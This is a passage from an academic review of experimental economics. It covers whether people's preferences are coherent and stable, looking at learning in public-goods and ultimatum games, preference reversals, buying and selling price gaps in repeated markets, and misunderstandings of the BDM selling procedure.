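If offers run up to $10, someone who overstates their price by a dollar loses five cents on average. Choosing the wrong bet can cost even less, since the average payoffs of Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets differed by one cent.

But the one-cent figure measures the loss from a mistake only for someone who cares only about the average payoff. A cautious person might much prefer the safe bet, and those students did say that their preferences were fairly strong. To work out how much an error matters to a person, the experimenter must already know that person's preferences. And low penalties, like low effort, don't explain why the errors tend to go in one direction. Harrison's argument is better as a warning to observers than as a defence of expected utility, since a choice is weak evidence for any theory of what a person wants if a mistake wouldn't matter to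 them.

### Why contributions fall

Binmore predicts that people who play a public-goods game repeatedly, with new partners each time, will gradually move from the habits of ordinary life towards an equilibrium of that game. As evidence, he reports that two 1995 surveys, by John Ledyard and David Sally, both found that 90% of participants ended up contributing nothing. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter later found the same decline in contributions over ten rounds. When they let players pay to punish those who gave little, cooperation rose instead.

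The decline is good evidence that first-round choices are a poor guide to later ones, but weaker evidence about what people want. Andreozzi (2022) explains in *Ken Binmore* that many economists think most players are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute as long as others do. When Urs Fischbacher and colleagues asked participants how much they would give if they could first see what the others gave, over half matched the others to some degree, and about 30% gave nothing regardless. Conditional cooperators would start by contributing, then stop once they noticed the free riders. By round ten, their beliefs would have changed but their preferences would not.

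This would also explain the "restart effect". When experimenters reshuffle the groups after cooperation has collapsed, people begin contributing again, as if they had forgotten the lesson. Andreozzi suggests Binmore could reply that someone who contributes a little after each restart and then stops loses only a few cents overall, which may be too little for them to learn from.

Two later experiments favour Binmore. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had some participants play against computers that contributed at random, and many of them still matched the computers' contributions. They can hardly have been returning a computer's kindness, so they had probably misunderstood the game. Andreozzi and colleagues asked people in every round how much they would give for each amount that others might give. Most were conditional cooperators early on, but by the tenth round about 60% were purely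 selfish. Changed beliefs about the other players can't explain this shift, because the question specified what the others would give.

Learning therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the decline. About 40% of participants were still not purely selfish after ten rounds. Some of those who became selfish may have understood the game from the start and lost their generosity after others let them down, in which case the experiment changed their preferences.

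An observer can also mistake selfish players for generous ones. In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, participants playing workers responded to high wages with extra effort, although employers couldn't penalise shirking. Binmore points out that in 16 of the 26 final rounds where workers had the chance to reciprocate a high wage, they made the least effort possible. In his model, only one player in eight is a committed reciprocator, who returns generosity until someone breaks the pattern. The selfish players gain by imitating the reciprocators, so everyone is generous until the last period. Anyone who stopped watching before then would conclude that all the players had a preference for reciprocity.

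### Why ultimatum offers don't fall

The ultimatum game is harder for Binmore to explain. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. In practice, proposers tend to offer much more, and responders often refuse low offers. Binmore concedes that behaviour hardly changes over about ten rounds, although that is enough to bring people near equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game with the same conflict as the public-goods game.

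Binmore replies that the game has many Nash equilibria. If the responder will refuse anything below half, the proposer does best by offering half, and the responder then has nothing to gain by changing strategy. The same reasoning works for any other split. Economists who expect tiny offers rely on a stricter idea, subgame perfection, which rules out threats that a selfish person wouldn't carry out. Binmore argues that people learning by trial and error needn't reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

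Andreozzi illustrates this with a game in which the proposer either splits €4 equally or keeps €3 and offers €1. Suppose 90% of proposers offer the equal split and 90% of responders would refuse the low offer. A proposer who switches to the low offer earns €3 only one time in ten, so their average income falls from €2 to €0.30. A responder who would refuse low offers receives one only one time in ten, so accepting them would raise their average income by only €0.10.

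The proposers therefore have seventeen times as much incentive to keep to the norm as the responders have to abandon it. If a fraction q of responders refuse low offers, a low offer earns the proposer €3(1 − q) on average, which is less than €2 whenever q is above one third. Proposers can therefore stop making low offers before enough responders learn to accept them, and after that a willingness to refuse costs responders nothing.

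This explains well how a norm can survive among selfish learners, but it is hard to reconcile with Binmore's own conditions. The responders keep refusing because they have almost no incentive to stop. Binmore counts their behaviour in favour of the theory because it fits an equilibrium, but by his second condition it shouldn't count for much either way.

Herbert Gintis, one of the economists Binmore was arguing against, answers more directly. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) point out that responders do refuse offers. Any split may be an equilibrium, but an outcome in which both players get nothing is not, because the responder would have done better to take the money. They also cite evidence that responders care how an offer came about. People refuse low offers less often when a computer generates the offer, or when they don't know how much money the proposer had. People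 rarely refuse if only the responder loses money by refusing and the proposer still keeps the proposed share.

Larger stakes don't change this much. Bertrand Munier and Costin Zaharia had people in France and Romania play five games for about $7 and five for fifty times as much. The lowest share that French participants would accept fell from about 35% to just under 30%, so at the higher stakes they were still prepared to refuse about $100 on average. In Romania, where wages were about a tenth of those in France, it fell from 16–20% to 11–15%. Within each level of stakes, the lowest acceptable share rose slightly with repetition. In Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth found that refusals declined slightly over ten rounds, but only when the stakes were about ten days' wages.

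These results make it hard to dismiss refusals as errors by people who hadn't thought about the money. They are compatible with both a wish to punish unfairness and a strong habit triggered by someone's unfair behaviour. Binmore's learning model can't distinguish the two, and Andreozzi accepts that such models don't describe people's motives. This matters little to an economist predicting offers, but an observer trying to learn what responders want needs to know which explanation is right.

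### Fitting a utility function anyway

Eckel and Gintis would give responders a utility function that includes fairness. Binmore has no objection in principle, but he says that with enough parameters an economist can fit such a function to any behaviour. The function should be judged by whether it predicts what the same people do in a new setting.

The best-known attempt is the theory of inequity aversion from Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In their formula, a person who is ahead of someone else loses β units of utility for every dollar of the gap. Giving the other person a dollar costs a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so the giver gains 2β − 1. If a proposer offers an even split for this reason, and not from fear of refusal, the offer shows only that their β is at least one half.

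In the public-goods game above, a player who is ahead of everyone else and contributes one more token loses 60 cents and narrows the gap with each of the others by a dollar, so they should contribute only if β is above 0.6. Two people with β of 0.55 and 0.7 could therefore use their tokens quite differently, even though they would make the same even offer. Binmore, following Avner Shaked, objects that Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6 from a wide range and explained that it "seemed more plausible to us". He adds that in his own experiments with two-stage ultimatum games, no utility function that depends only on the two players' money fits the data.

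Eckel and Gintis have better evidence from a simpler task. James Andreoni and John Miller asked people to divide money with a stranger, and varied how much each dollar given away was worth to the recipient. The participants' choices passed a standard test of revealed preference, so a stable ranking could have produced them. Binmore's claim that beginners aren't maximising anything therefore seems too broad, though passing the test doesn't show that the same ranking would govern the participants' choices elsewhere.

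### Who decides where a theory applies?

The axioms of expected utility include no condition about practice, so a person who violates independence violates it whether or not they have seen such gambles before. Binmore therefore has to add his conditions from outside the theory, and economists disagree about whether that is legitimate.

In *Experiments and the domain of economic theory*, Cubitt (2005) distinguishes three sets of situations. The base domain contains those where the theory's predictions are fairly clear. For expected utility theory, this includes a choice between two gambles with stated odds. The domain of intended application contains what economists want to explain, such as how people buy insurance. The domain of legitimate testing contains those whose results count for or against the theory. Cubitt argues that the testing domain isn't generally limited to the intended one.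 He presumes that an experiment in the base domain is a fair test unless there is a compelling reason to expect people to follow the theory more closely in the intended domain.

Santos (2010), reviewing a book that Cubitt wrote with Nicholas Bardsley and others, explains that someone like Binmore can't dismiss a result just by noting that the laboratory differs from the market. He has to say why the difference matters, in a way that suggests a new test. If the test supports him, he must accept that the theory covers less than economists had thought. A defender who blames inexperience for an anomaly can't then use expected utility to explain the decisions of inexperienced people.

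In *Economics in the lab*, Guala (2005) describes a dispute over the scope of economic theories. Some experimenters hold that a theory applies wherever its assumptions are met, so any laboratory task that satisfies them is a fair test. Defenders of the theory reply that its domain is narrower than a literal reading suggests. Guala rejects the experimenters' argument because he thinks economic theories are incomplete. This helps Binmore by allowing him to add conditions, but it isn't evidence that he has added the right ones.

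Eckel and Gintis propose different conditions from Binmore's. They think the standard model works in markets with many anonymous traders and enforceable contracts, where nobody can achieve fairness by acting alone. They agree with Binmore about Smith's markets but disagree with him about experienced people who deal with each other face to face.

Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, compare modern defenders of discovered preferences with Vilfredo Pareto, who removed psychology from economics in the early 1900s and made economics a separate science of rational choice. According to a summary in the Theopolis Institute's *Psychology and Economics* (2018), Pareto limited economics to "logical" action, in which people reason correctly from true premises about how to get what they want. *Vilfredo Pareto's Theory of Action* says he held that some environments elicit such action and others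 don't, which is close to Binmore's position. Bruni and Sugden argue that both Pareto and the modern defenders must find a defensible way to mark out the domain of economics and must justify the assumption that preferences inside it are consistent and stable. Binmore's three conditions address the first problem, but even if they solve it, he still needs evidence for the assumption.

### Can anyone fix "adequate" and "ample" in advance?

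Vernon Smith himself raised the main difficulty in *Method in Experiment* (2002). He imagines an experimenter whose participants don't choose as a theory predicts, and a critic who says that the payoffs were too small. The experimenter repeats the study with much higher payoffs. If the prediction fails again, the critic can ask for still more money, and no result will ever refute the theory. If it succeeds at, say, twenty times the original pay, the experimenter has found by trial a number that the theory could not have supplied. Smith asks of the payoffs, "What is adequate?", and thinks it a minor scandal that theorists complain of inadequate payoffs when their models give the same answer at every level of payoff.

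Learning time raises the same problem, and adding more of it can also change other conditions of the experiment. Smith notes that it takes 20 people to run ten rounds of a two-person game in which everyone gets a new partner each round, and that people in larger groups trust each other less. Lower cooperation in a longer session may therefore be due to practice, group size, or both.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2008), in *Some Methodological Issues in Experimental Economics*, quotes a textbook that puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must guess what makes the laboratory different from the real world. She thinks this asks too much of them, because an experimenter can't claim to have found a real effect merely because nobody has spotted a flaw. A critic need only name a kind of flaw that is known to undermine such inferences, and the experimenter must then show how to get round it.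 But an objection isn't legitimate if the critic would raise it however strict the test was.

By this standard, it is reasonable to ask whether any experiment that finds an anomaly met Binmore's conditions. The decline in contributions in public-goods games shows that subjects' inexperience can mislead an experimenter. But if an experiment on beginners can't show that people lack coherent preferences, it can't show that they have them either.

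As with Plott's hypothesis, a partial remedy is to set the standard beforehand, using a task with a known answer. Participants could practise selling a card worth exactly $2 until they reliably ask for $2, and only then price bets. If their prices still contradicted their choices, a defender could no longer say that the participants didn't understand the selling procedure. Binmore's learning models also help, because they predict beforehand that learning will be slow close to an equilibrium.

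That last excuse doesn't apply to most of the anomalies that started this debate. Someone choosing between two gambles has no other players to respond to, so mutual expectations can't keep them making a bad choice. If ten rounds are enough to learn the prisoner's dilemma, a defender should say whether ten are enough for a simple pair of bets and, if not, why not and how many would be enough.

### Everyday decisions

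Binmore's best example of an everyday decision that people learn from is whether to cheat on their taxes. People file every year and can lose a lot of money. In a survey he cites, the share of Americans who thought tax cheating was acceptable rose from 11% to 17% in five years, and the head of the tax authority explained that honest people who watch others cheat come to feel like "chumps". Binmore argues that anyone designing an institution should assume that people will eventually find its loopholes, however well they behave at first. It makes sense for the designer to ignore beginners, since the aim is to predict how people will act in the long run.

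Someone who wants to know what a particular person prefers often can't wait for that person to learn from repeated choices. A patient choosing between surgery and drugs faces a complicated problem with high stakes and usually gets one attempt. The stakes satisfy only one of Binmore's conditions and don't make up for the lack of practice. By his own standard, the patient's choice is outside the theory's scope, so an observer shouldn't infer a utility function from it.

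## Do inconsistencies disappear with practice, incentives and markets?

Plott and Binmore both predict that anomalies will fade as people gain experience. Experimenters have tested this by having people repeat the same decisions, often in markets, and the results vary by anomaly. The gap between buying and selling prices usually shrinks. The common-ratio effect becomes rarer among people who see how their gambles turn out. Preference reversal stayed almost unchanged in one set of repeated markets and turned into its opposite in another. Even when an anomaly fades, that doesn't prove Plott right, because people may have copied the market prices they saw without learning anything about what they want.

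### One real choice per person

If people discover their preferences as they go, an experiment that asks each person many questions is hard to interpret. Someone who answers one common-ratio problem early in a session and its partner later may contradict themselves only because they learned something in between. Asking many questions can also weaken incentives, because experimenters often pay for only one question drawn at random. Each answer in a twenty-question session then has a one-in-twenty chance of counting, so participants may not think hard about any of them.

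Cubitt and colleagues worked out which confounds to expect if the hypothesis is true, and argued for giving each person just one distinct choice for real money. To test for the common-ratio effect this way, an experimenter could give one group the first of Kahneman and Tversky's two problems and another group the second. If assignment is random and everyone follows expected utility, about the same share of each group should take the safer gamble.

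Cubitt and colleagues reviewed tests that used the single-choice design and found the same violations of independence as in other experiments. They concluded that the hypothesis doesn't justify doubts about whether these effects are real. Their review makes it hard to blame the violations on long questionnaires or diluted incentives. But people who make only one choice have had little chance to practise, so a defender of Plott can still ask what they would do after more experience.

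### Practice with gambles

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, gave 52 people fifteen common-ratio problems, each a pair of choices like Kahneman and Tversky's. Half got feedback on how their choices turned out, while the other half could learn only by thinking. With feedback, the share of pairs in which people's choices contradicted expected utility theory fell from 47% in the first five problems to 28% in the last five. Without feedback, it went from 63% to 67%.

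The two groups may have differed from the start. On the first problem, when feedback could hardly have had an effect, 12 of the 26 people in the feedback group contradicted expected utility, compared with 18 of the 26 in the other group. Still, feedback made the anomaly rarer, since only the feedback group improved. The contradictions that remained in that group's last five problems were not evenly balanced slips, because 26 showed the common-ratio effect and 11 showed the reverse.

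Two people in the group without feedback showed the common-ratio effect in all fifteen problems. Their choices were stable, but no utility function fits them. An observer who treats stability as a sign that someone has finished learning would have to conclude that these two people's true preferences violate expected utility.

In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, van de Kuilen looked at how feedback might produce such a change. In prospect theory, people multiply the utility of a prize by a decision weight w(p) instead of its probability p. Someone who takes the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000 must satisfy:

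w(0.2)/w(0.25) > u(3,000)/u(4,000) > w(0.8)

If the weights equal the probabilities, the left and right ends are both 0.8, so no value fits between them. But suppose the person treats 80% as if it were 60%, 25% as if it were 29%, and 20% as if it were 26%. The left end is then about 0.9 and the right end is 0.6, so anyone who values 3,000 between 60% and 90% as much as 4,000 will show the effect.

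Van de Kuilen estimated these weights for 62 people who made repeated choices. The weights moved significantly closer to the actual probabilities among those who saw the result after every choice, but not among those who saw no results. Repetition alone may therefore do little to reduce inconsistency. The Zurich students in the response-time experiment faced each pair of gambles eleven times and still showed common-ratio reversals.

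Both of van de Kuilen's experiments support Plott's claim that feedback makes choices more coherent. But feedback may do this without revealing a preference that was already there. Someone who plays similar gambles repeatedly may start to think about average winnings, which is sensible for a long series of bets but may not reflect how they feel about a gamble they will face only once, such as an operation.

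### When buying and selling prices converge

The evidence for Plott's hypothesis is strongest for the endowment effect. In a field experiment in a sports card market, John List (2003) found that the most experienced traders had the smallest gap between buying and selling prices. Experience may not have been the cause, since people who hate parting with their possessions are unlikely to become regular traders. List (2011) addressed this in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* by having the experimenter provide the market experience, and concluded that experience alone can eliminate the anomaly.

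Several laboratory experiments since 1987 have also found that the gap shrinks when people repeat an auction. Many used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid. In the selling version, the person who asks for the least sells at the second-lowest asking price. As in the BDM procedure, people do best by stating what the good is worth to them.

But a second-price auction can narrow the gap even if nobody learns anything. Suppose five buyers bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 for a mug, and five sellers ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7. The middle bid is £3 and the middle ask is £5, so the gap is £2. The price is £4 in both the buyers' and the sellers' auctions. If everyone then moves halfway towards that price, the middle bid rises to £3.50 and the middle ask falls to £4.50, which halves the gap.

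Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran repeated ten-person auctions for coffee mugs and compared the second-price rule with a ninth-price rule, under which buyers see a price near the bottom of the bids and sellers see one near the top of the asks. Bids rose and asks fell over the rounds with the second-price rule, but bids fell and asks rose with the ninth-price rule. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the rule shouldn't have mattered.

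An experimenter can avoid this bias by setting the price at the middle bid or ask. In the example, buyers would then see £3 and sellers £5, so copying would bring valuations closer together within each group without closing the gap between the groups. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* that the gap also shrank in median-price auctions, so copying can't explain all of the earlier results. But they also found that people's valuations moved towards the prices they had seen.

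### Refining, market discipline and shaping

Economists have three accounts of why an anomaly might fade in a repeated market. In the refining account, people learn what they want and how to get it, so everyone's stated values move towards their true values. In the market-discipline account, people correct only the errors that have caused them a loss. In the shaping account, people's values move towards the prices they see.

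Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £3 to its owner, who asks £4 for it. The table shows what each account predicts she will do after seeing the market price.

| Market price | Refining | Market discipline | Shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £3.50 | Ask falls towards £3 | Ask falls towards £3 | Ask falls towards £3.50 |
| £8.00 | Ask falls towards £3 | Ask stays at £4 | Ask rises towards £8 |

When the price is £3.50, she misses a profitable sale, and all three accounts predict that she will lower her ask. Seeing her lower it therefore does little to show which account is right. When the price is £8, she sells for £8 whether she asks £3 or £4, so her error loses her no money, and the accounts make different predictions. An experimenter who wants to distinguish the accounts therefore needs to show people prices that are far from what their goods are worth to them.

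In an experiment with 204 students, *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) put sellers with different tickets into the same market without telling them what the others had. Some sellers had a poor ticket, with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9. An equal number had a good ticket, with a 20% chance of £7 and an 80% chance of £14. One more seller had a ticket that paid either £7 or £9. Each seller's ask had to be within the range of their ticket's two prizes, so the middle ask, which set the price, always fell between £7 and £9.

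The poor ticket paid only £3.40 on average, so its owners could sell at prices that were high for their ticket. In the first seven rounds, 93% of them sold at least six times, so asking too much seldom lost them a sale. Over eight rounds, their average ask rose from £4.64 to £5.67. In control markets, where everyone had the poor ticket, the average ask fell from £4.25 to £3.83. The good ticket's owners saw prices that were low for their ticket, and their average ask fell from £10.91 to £10.09. In their control markets, it fell only from £11.17 to £10.97.

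Refining would have changed asks in about the same way in both kinds of market, and market discipline would not have changed most asks in the mixed markets. Shaping predicts what happened. Isoni and colleagues mention that owners of the poor ticket may also have asked for more in the hope of prolonging their good fortune. This might explain why their asks moved more than the other group's, but not why owners of the good ticket lowered theirs.

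*Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation* (Corrigan, Drichoutis and colleagues, 2011) describes another possibility, which it calls detachment. People whose bids are far from the price learn that they have almost no chance of affecting the outcome, so they stop bidding carefully. This may partly explain the mug auction results. But carelessness alone should make asks more scattered, and the asks for the poor ticket became only slightly more scattered while their average rose by about a pound.

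Isoni and colleagues then moved the same people into markets where everyone had the same ticket, so that asking too much could be costly. Owners of the poor ticket lowered their asks as soon as they heard they had joined a new group, before seeing any new prices, which suggests they partly sensed they had been asking too much. The poor ticket's market price then fell from £5.53 to £4.42 over eight rounds, still above the £3.68 at which its control markets had ended. The good ticket ended at £10.33, below the £10.93 in its control markets. Both differences from the controls were only just statistically significant. In a separate treatment with a different ticket, the experimenters influenced people's price expectations before the first round, and this also still affected market prices eight rounds later.

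Market discipline therefore removed only some of the effect of shaping. An observer shouldn't expect it to correct everyone, because people who lose nothing by their errors have no reason to change. So even an accurate market price can't confirm that a particular seller's ask reflects their true valuation.

### Preference reversal in repeated markets

In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in repeated second-price selling auctions. Preference reversals became less lopsided and, to a lesser extent, less frequent. This seems to support Plott's hypothesis, but people's asks also followed earlier prices, which are low in this kind of auction. The price of a long shot has more room to fall than that of a safe bet, whose value must be close to its modest prize. Copying low earlier prices would therefore mostly lower the asks for long shots, which would eliminate some reversals.

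*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) studied both anomalies in the same experiment and used median prices to limit this bias. In groups of five or seven, 175 students bought and sold a long shot (a 19% chance of £18) and a safe bet (an 81% chance of £4), repeating each auction six times. After all the auctions, they chose between the two bets. The table compares the first and last rounds.

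| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between a person's selling and buying prices, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap between a person's selling and buying prices, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Average gap between market selling and buying prices, long shot | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Average gap between market selling and buying prices, safe bet | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| Students who chose the safe bet but asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
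| Students who chose the long shot but asked more for the safe bet | 10 | 19 |
| Students who chose the safe bet but bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
| Students who chose the long shot but bid more for the safe bet | 10 | 12 |

As the market-discipline account predicts, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank for individuals but didn't disappear, while the last-round gaps in market prices were too small to distinguish from zero. Preference reversals were about as common at the end as at the beginning. With selling prices, they became less concentrated in one direction, but the total rose from 59 to 61, and with buying prices they barely changed.

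If market discipline reduces errors, people whose bids are close to the market price should be the most reliable, because small errors are most likely to cost them money. Loomes and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 58 students whose last-round asks for both bets were within 50p of the market price. Of these, 29% chose the safe bet but asked more for the long shot, compared with 24% of all students. There were too few reversals in market prices for a useful test.

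The two anomalies may respond differently to practice because they have different causes. Someone who is used to haggling may start by asking too much and bidding too little, then learn from repeated auctions that this doesn't help. That would close the gap between buying and selling prices. But people who anchor on the £18 prize can understand the auction perfectly and still overprice the long shot. Loomes and colleagues point out that trading gives people no feedback that they have overvalued the long shot relative to the safe bet. Even in the last round, students asked £4.14 for it on average, although its average payoff was £3.42.

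The students practised pricing the bets six times but chose between them only once. Loomes and colleagues argue that more practice at choosing could have increased the usual kind of reversal, because people tend to become more cautious when they repeat choices. More students would then choose the safe bet, and if their prices stayed the same, more of them would reverse. A more serious limitation is that nobody played the bets until the end of the experiment, so the students learned the prices at which other people would trade but had no experience of paying for a long shot and losing.

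In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) ran two experiments and found that people lowered their bids after a bad result in the market but showed little sign of following past prices. Some market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal, but with further experience the opposite anomaly appeared, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet.

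A reaction to losses could explain both stages. A long shot usually loses, so people who keep playing it have many occasions to lower their bids. At some point their bids match their choices, and a researcher who stopped the experiment there would conclude that they had discovered their preferences. But if they were moving towards a true value, they should have stopped when they reached it. They seem to have kept lowering their bids because they were still losing.

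Corrigan and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing market prices or simply from repeating the task. They disagreed about whether auctions should include repeated rounds with price feedback, and designed the experiment together to settle the matter. In Athens, 71 students chose between the bets in each of three pairs, then bid to buy each of the six bets in ten rounds of second-price auctions. After each round, all the students saw the winner's ID number, but only some saw the second-highest bid.

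Reversals generally became less common over the rounds, but price feedback wasn't the reason. Students who saw prices committed more reversals in the early rounds than those who didn't, and by round ten the difference had practically disappeared. Reversals for the highest-paying pair became more common among students who didn't see prices. Corrigan and colleagues speculate that students who knew they would see prices thought there was a game to play and experimented with their first bids. In a second experiment, people bid for tokens with a known cash value, and those who saw prices bid further from that value.

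This is awkward for Plott's supporters, who often credit markets with making people rational, but less so for Plott, who also wrote about reflection and practice. The results may differ partly because of the number of rounds, the type of auction and whether people played the bets during the experiment, but no experiment has varied all three.

### Which of the four claims survive?

Practice makes choices more coherent in some tasks. It helps when people trade goods they know, such as sports cards, and when they learn that an auction doesn't reward haggling. It partly helps when people choose between gambles and see the results. The evidence that it helps is weakest when people must put a price on a gamble, because their prices can still contradict their choices after many rounds. Steady choices can also be wrong, as they were in the fruit game.

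The claim that ordinary life supplies enough practice is harder to defend. The most effective lessons in the laboratory are money pumps like the one Lichtenstein and Slovic showed their students. Loomes and colleagues report that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found in 1990 that people who lost money this way soon stopped making reversals, even with new bets. Todd Cherry and colleagues later found that the lesson carried over to imaginary gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a subsequent experiment, hypothetical examples of money pumps worked too.

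Most people rarely encounter money pumps except in scams, and Loomes and colleagues suggest that people protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent. Trading for a living does not remove every anomaly either. In 2002, List found that even professional sports-card dealers sometimes valued a set of goods less when it included extra items, an anomaly known as the "more is less" effect.

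The claim that people settle on the same valuations whatever prices they see along the way fares worst. Tufano tested it with 200 students, who stated the least they would accept to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. Everyone tasted the mixture first, and those who sold had to drink it on the spot, so they could learn what it was like. Differences between the 32 markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asking prices in the first of six rounds, which is consistent with chance, and 57% in the last. Students' asking prices had moved closer to those of others in their own market, while prices in different markets had diverged.

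Shaping predicts this pattern. However, the experimenters wrote all the asks on a blackboard, so people may have been influenced by each other's asks as well as by the market price. Either way, how much people wanted to be paid to drink the mixture depended on which room they were in.

Shaping varies in strength, and its limits are unclear. Jay Corrigan and colleagues describe a study by List and Jason Shogren in which a $1 increase in the posted price was associated with an increase of only eight cents in the median bid for unfamiliar goods, and no increase for familiar ones. But when Corrigan and Matthew Rousu planted bidders to bid unusually high for a chocolate bar, the amount other people would pay rose by 96% over ten rounds, compared with 3% without the planted bidders. Chocolate is a familiar good, so familiarity doesn't always prevent shaping.

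None of these experiments settles whether people have coherent preferences before they start. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people have real but imprecise preferences, a compromise that fits their own results. A seller may be sure that a ticket is worth between £3 and £5 to them, but unable to be more precise. If they ask £6 and miss a chance to sell for £5.50, they know they have made a mistake and lower their ask. But if the price is £4, neither selling nor keeping the ticket is clearly a mistake, so market discipline gives them no reason to change their ask.

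Earlier prices can then affect where in this range the seller's ask settles, and more rounds needn't remove the effect. If the seller eventually asks £4.20 every time, an observer can reasonably infer that the ticket is worth roughly that much to the seller, but not that the seller prefers the ticket to £4.10, because the seller might have settled on £3.60 after seeing lower prices.

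## How can a mistake be told apart from a preference?

Suppose someone asks £6 for a lottery ticket that pays £3.40 on average. They may enjoy gambling or may have misunderstood how the sale works, and the price would be the same either way. More rounds of trading may not help, because people's prices can become stable without matching what the ticket is worth to them. The observer needs information besides the choices. Experimenters have obtained it by having people sell something whose value everyone knows, and by showing people their own conflicting choices and asking what they want to change.

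### A card worth $2

Timothy Cason and Charles Plott knew the right answer beforehand in their experiment with the $2 card, published in 2014. Each student could sell the card back to them under the BDM procedure, in which the seller receives a randomly drawn offer if it is at least as high as the stated price. The student wrote a price on the front of the card, then turned it over and removed a piece of tape to see the offer. Offers ranged from zero to a maximum that varied by card between $4 and $8.

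As in any BDM sale, students do best by asking for the card's value, $2. A student who asks $3 and then uncovers an offer of $2.50 keeps the card and redeems it for $2. Asking $2 would have earned them $2.50, so the mistake costs them 50 cents.

Only 41 of the 245 students (16.7%) asked for an amount within five cents of $2. With a second card, 76 of 244 (31.1%) got it right, and students whose first result had exposed their error were more likely to correct it. The wrong answers were mostly too high, and they rose with the highest possible offer.

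Cason and Plott concluded that some students thought they would receive the price they asked for, as in an ordinary sale. They call this a failure to recognise the game form, meaning the rules that turn people's actions into outcomes. When people have a game-form misconception, their choices don't accurately reflect their preferences. The table shows how the sale looks to a student with this misconception.

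| Offer | Real payment for asking $2 | Real payment for asking $3 | Imagined payment for asking $2 | Imagined payment for asking $3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $2.00 | $3.00 |

Under the imagined rules, asking $3 is never worse than asking $2 and sometimes better. If every offer from 0 to M is equally likely, this student expects an asking price of s to bring in, on average:

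2 × s/M + s × (1 − s/M)

The first term covers offers that are too low, which leave the student with a $2 card. The total is largest at s = 1 + M/2, so the best price seems to be $3 when offers run up to $4 and $5 when they run up to $8.

If the card were a mug, the experimenter would find that sellers asked more for it when the range of possible offers was wider, and might conclude that they had constructed their preferences from an irrelevant number. Buyers with the matching misconception would think they had to pay whatever they bid. If the mug were worth $2 to everyone, a bid of $1 would seem best to buyers, while sellers would ask $3 or more, and the experimenter would report a large endowment effect.

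For this reason Cason and Plott argue that economists shouldn't equate choice with preference. A student who writes "$3" on the form has chosen a number, which reflects a preference about money only through what the student thinks the form does. An observer who treated the number as a direct statement of preference would conclude that the student prefers $2 to $2.50.

### Which mistake is it?

Plott had already helped find this kind of confusion in a simpler game. Two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one player picks 30 and the other 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Zero is therefore never a worse choice than any other number, yet most people choose something else, and some researchers took this as evidence that people can't think strategically. Chou, McConnell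 and colleagues (2009), in *The Control of Game Form Recognition in Experiments*, traced these choices to instructions and procedures that left people confused about the game.

In both experiments, the experimenters know that participants made a mistake, but it is harder to know which one. If the students selling cards thought they would receive their own asking price, they should do well when the sale really works that way. Bull, Courty and colleagues tested Cason and Plott's explanation this way in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). They broadly replicated the original results, but the misconception that fitted people's prices under BDM couldn't also explain their choices in closely related tasks. Even when people saw the BDM sale and the ordinary sale side by side and were warned that the two were different, they treated them as the same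 task.

Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, tried to make the confusion worse. They gave 269 students in Athens a card worth €5 to sell, with offers of up to €8. The best asking price was €5 under BDM, and €6.50 in a sale where the seller received the price they named. Just before naming a price, each student had four seconds to memorise either one letter or a string of six. If people replace a hard set of rules with an easier one, those with six letters to remember should do so more often.

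Drichoutis and Nayga found no sign of this. The students with six letters made larger errors under BDM, but random choice explained their prices better than a belief that they would receive their own price. The extra load mainly affected students who scored lower on a reasoning test and hardly changed behaviour in the ordinary sale.

These results support Cason and Plott's warning more than their diagnosis. This matters because an observer can't correct for a mistake without knowing what it was. Suppose someone asks $7 for a mug, with offers of up to $10. If they understand the procedure, the mug is worth $7 to them. If they expect to receive their own price, the best price to ask for a mug worth v is (10 + v)/2, so the mug is worth $4 to them. If they picked $7 at random, it is no evidence of the mug's value to them.

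Preventing mistakes may be easier than interpreting them. Drichoutis and Nayga describe an idea from the economist Shengwu Li, who calls a strategy obviously right if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative. Asking $2 for the card fails this test, since it might bring in only $2, while asking $3 might bring in $4 or more. Li found that people bid correctly more often when the price rises and they only decide when to drop out than in a sealed second-price auction, although the best strategy is equivalent in both.

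### Does the gap between buying and selling prices come from confusion?

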